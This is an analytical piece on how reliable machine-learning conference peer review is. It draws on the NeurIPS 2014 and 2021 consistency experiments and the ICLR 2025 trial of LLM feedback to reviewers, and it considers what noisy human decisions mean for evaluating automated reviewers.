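NeurIPS has twice tested whether different reviewers would reach the same decision on a paper, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Program chairs Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014. The 2021 chairs ran a larger one, without telling reviewers that a second copy of the paper existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment.

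| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The chance figures are the disagreement rates we would expect if each committee accepted papers at random, at the acceptance rate seen in the experiment. In 2021 the acceptance rate was 22.7%, so two random committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but a rerun of either conference would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

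Many of these disagreements were mild. The 2021 chairs surveyed area chairs whose committees had reached opposite decisions, and 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. Others involved a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or close earlier work, that only one committee had noticed. However, the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these count as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%.

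In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 after the replies and discussion. A whole round of discussion hardly increased their agreement, so the slightly longer discussions at ICLR probably wouldn't have brought two committees closer either. The comparison is imperfect because some NeurIPS authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them higher scores.

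### How reliable is one score?

Several estimates of reliability are available, and they differ mainly in whether they compare separate committees or reviewers within one committee:

| Basis of the estimate | One score | Average of four (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, separate committees | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| NeurIPS 2014, model fitted to all scores | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| NeurIPS 2021, separate committees | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
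| ICLR 2025, reviewers of the same paper, without withdrawn papers | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| ICLR 2025, reviewers of the same paper, all papers | 0.43 | 0.75 |

We calculated the 0.29 from the 2014 correlation, assuming three reviewers per committee. The 2021 range comes from Huang and depends on whether committees usually had four reviewers or three. The first ICLR estimate comes from *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), by a different Huang. The second comes from the Huang who gave the 2021 range, and it falls to 0.37 without withdrawn papers, which tend to have low scores and so widen the range of quality.

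The 0.50 comes from a slightly more detailed model than the one above. Cortes and Lawrence split reviewer error into a fixed offset for how harsh or generous each reviewer is, and a subjective opinion of the particular paper. They estimated variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for subjective opinion. After removing the offset, they concluded that about half of the remaining variation in scores was subjective.

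They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But that correlation is between averages of several scores, and we calculate that their model predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between averages of three scores. The model therefore seems to overestimate how much reviewers from separate committees agree.

A likely reason is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another. Huang notes that disagreement among ICLR reviewers falls by 9% to 10% after the rebuttal. In a model fitted to final scores, this convergence counts as evidence of quality, even though a separate committee might have converged on a different verdict. Estimates from separate committees are therefore more trustworthy, and they suggest a reliability of about 0.30 for a single score.

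So reviewers of the same paper often give quite different ratings. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared the ratings of about 112,000 pairs of ICLR reviewers on a scale with only even numbers, unlike ICLR 2025's. Only 34% of the pairs gave the same rating, and 20% differed by at least four points.

### How much could the suggestions have helped?

With a reliability of 0.30 for one score, the average of four has a reliability of

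4 × 0.30 / (1 + 3 × 0.30) = 0.632

If feedback leads an extra 17% of reviewers to revise (the gap between recipients and the control group), and each revision cuts the variance of that reviewer's error by 10%, the average error variance falls by 1.7%. The reliability of the four-score average then rises only to about 0.636. A conference could get the same gain by averaging 4.07 reviewers per paper instead of 4.

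The effect on decisions would be just as small. If a conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average scores, two committees would disagree on about 25.1% of papers without the feedback and 25.0% with it. For a conference the size of ICLR 2025, that is about 16 fewer disagreements among 11,553 papers. (All of this is our arithmetic, and the disagreement rates assume that quality and error follow normal distributions.)

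The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if every extra revision removed the reviewer's error completely, reliability would rise to only 0.674. Adding a fifth reviewer to each paper would raise it to 0.682 but would take much more of reviewers' time.

The illustration probably overstates the gain in reliability. A revision can make a score more reliable only if the reviewer changes the score, and feedback raised the share of reviewers who did so before the rebuttal period by 0.6 percentage points. If each of those extra score changes removed a typical reviewer's entire error, and feedback didn't alter any other scores, reliability would rise from 0.632 to about 0.633.

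The agent could also do little to reduce most kinds of error, because it couldn't see scores, couldn't add new criticisms and rarely flagged misreadings.

### Two routes to better decisions

Feedback could improve decisions by changing scores or by changing how area chairs use the reviews. The trial measured only the effect on scores, and only partly. Average scores didn't change, which suggests that reviewers didn't become more lenient or harsher overall, but the averages don't show whether scores became more reliable.

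A trial that compares only average scores can't detect changes in how closely reviewers agree. If two reviewers rate a paper 3 and 8, then change their ratings to 5 and 6 after receiving suggestions, they agree much more closely, but the average is still 5.5. The average would also stay the same if their ratings moved from 5 and 6 to 3 and 8.

The second route to better decisions is through clearer arguments in the revised reviews, which could have helped area chairs discount bad objections even though scores stayed the same. An area chair who reads only that "the novelty is limited" can do little except count the score. If the reviewer also names the earlier method the paper resembles, the area chair can judge whether the objection deserves the weight the reviewer gave it.

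Huang's simulations give a rough idea of how much room there is to make scores a better signal. He modelled decisions using only the average and spread of scores. Two simulated committees with four reviewers each disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the 2021 experiment. When he added randomness at the decision stage, to represent everything that scores don't explain, disagreement rose to 25.7%.

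This is an upper limit on the role of area chairs, since Huang treated everything that scores couldn't explain as independent noise. Still, a difference of nearly four percentage points is much larger than the 0.1 points in our illustration. If the suggestions improved decisions at all, they may well have done so through their effect on area chairs, which nobody studied.

A small experiment could test this. Two area chairs would independently read the same paper with the same scores, and each would make a recommendation. For a random half of the papers, both would read the original reviews, and for the other half, the revised ones. If the revisions help, the two should agree more often on papers with revised reviews. The organizers would also need to check that agreement didn't rise because longer reviews led both area chairs to the same mistake.

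### Tests that the existing data allow

The trial's three arms can be used to test directly whether scores became more reliable. The team could calculate the variance of each paper's ratings as they stood just before the rebuttal period. If the suggestions reduced error, this variance should be lower on average for papers whose reviews were all selected for feedback than for papers with none selected. Ratings from after the rebuttal would be less useful because reviewers would have read one another's reviews by then.

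Scores for the same paper could vary less simply because reviewers became more timid and chose scores nearer the middle of the scale, which would make bad papers harder to tell from good ones. The team should therefore also compare how much average ratings vary between papers, and use both figures to estimate reliability in each arm. Advice from one model might also have pushed reviewers of the same paper towards the same mistaken view, which would look like higher reliability. This risk seems small because the agent commented only on points that reviewers had already made.

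The simplest version of the test would probably miss a realistic effect. We calculate that with about 3,850 papers in each arm, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5% in error variance. For a fall that large, each revision caused by feedback would have to cut the reviewer's error variance by more than a third.

The team could do much better by measuring how the spread of ratings changed after feedback arrived. It must have had the ratings from before and after, because it reported how many reviewers edited them. Most reviewers didn't change their ratings in this period, so the changes vary much less than the ratings themselves, and a small difference between the arms would be easier to detect.

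Papers in the "half" arm allow a different comparison. For example, if a paper has two selected and two unselected reviews, we can compare the gap between the two selected ratings with the gap between the two unselected ratings. All four reviewers judged the same paper, so its quality cancels out of both gaps. If the suggestions reduced error, the gap between the selected ratings should be smaller on average. This test uses less data from each paper, but its advantage is that a divisive paper affects both gaps.

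Neither test can show whether reviewers agreed on the right verdict. That needs an outside measure of quality, and the obvious candidates are poor. Acceptance, for example, is partly circular because area chairs base their decisions on the scores, so an undeserved high rating helps a paper get accepted and then looks correct because the paper was accepted.

Citations are more independent of the scores, but they also reflect a paper's topic and how many people hear about it. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after NeurIPS 2014 and compared them with reviewers' scores:

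| Papers | Number | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 414 | 0.05 |
| Rejected, but found online later | 680 | 0.22 |

The first correlation is indistinguishable from zero. This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves little variation to compare. Reviewers' confidence predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts readers. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

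Randomization would help with some of these problems, since the arms should contain similar mixes of popular and unpopular topics. But citations could reveal only a large improvement in the scores, and the trial's results make only a small one plausible. If average scores had a correlation of 0.20 with citations, a rise in reliability from 0.632 to 0.636 would raise that correlation to only about 0.201 (our arithmetic).

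A search of arXiv turned up no reanalysis of the trial by arm, and we know of no public list of which reviews ICLR selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues link to the agent's code, but these tests need more than that. The other data are easier to find. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), for example, relates the variance of each paper's scores to its decision for 23,444 ICLR papers. But the public dataset that Huang used contains only final scores, so outsiders would also need the ratings from before the rebuttal. The ICLR team could run the tests itself, or release anonymous arm labels and pre-rebuttal ratings for others to use.

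### Reviews as an answer key for automated reviewers

Reliability also matters outside the conference, because researchers use ICLR's public reviews and decisions to train and test automated reviewers. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several language-model reviewers with different priorities, such as theory or experiments, assess a paper, and another model weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. They tested it on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025.

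The test treated ICLR's official decision as the correct answer. The best version of the system matched 81.8% of the accept-or-reject decisions, and the average human reviewer matched 83.9%. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped determine the decisions.

Clearer reviews don't remove the noise from accept/reject decisions used as an answer key. A borderline paper accepted because it happened to draw generous reviewers still counts as a correct acceptance, however well those reviewers explained their scores. In our model of a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, a system that knew every paper's true quality would match only about 81.5% of decisions. If feedback raised reliability to 0.636, this match rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points.

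ReviewerToo's test set was probably easier than the conference as a whole, so its result doesn't show that it has reached the ceiling. Sahu and colleagues included every paper that ICLR had chosen for an oral or spotlight presentation, but only 300 of the 3,115 accepted as posters. Oral and spotlight papers therefore make up about two-thirds of the accepted papers in the test, compared with 16% at the conference (our arithmetic). Nearly half of the rejected papers in the test had been withdrawn by their authors. Oral, spotlight and withdrawn papers all tend to be further from the borderline, where noise matters most.

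Huang and Zhou estimate that even a perfect measure of paper quality would have a correlation of only 0.815 with average reviewer scores at ICLR 2025. The maximum rises to 0.951 in a sample of 232 papers spread evenly across most of the rating scale, which shows how much the choice of papers can matter. Their own automated ratings had correlations of only 0.42 in that sample and 0.20 across all scored submissions. Noise in the reviewer scores can explain only part of why these correlations are so low. The ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that read only titles and abstracts.

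The same problem arises in other fields. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues that low agreement among expert reviewers limits how closely any outside system can match them, so a weak correlation with expert scores doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at evaluating proposals. To tell whether the model is good or bad, developers need to know how noisy the human scores are.

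More specific reviews could still be useful for training a model to write reviews. The model might learn to name the missing baseline instead of complaining that the baselines are weak. Sahu and colleagues rated the text of reviews separately from the decisions, using a language model to judge qualities such as depth, clarity and whether a criticism came with concrete suggestions. The ICLR suggestions were much more likely to affect this kind of rating than to affect the accuracy of the decisions.

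However, some text that developers would treat as human-written came from the agent. By our calculation, reviewers incorporated at least one suggestion in about one in ten ICLR 2025 reviews, sometimes word for word. A developer who trains a model on these reviews is partly teaching it to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and can't remove the affected reviews without knowing which ones received feedback.
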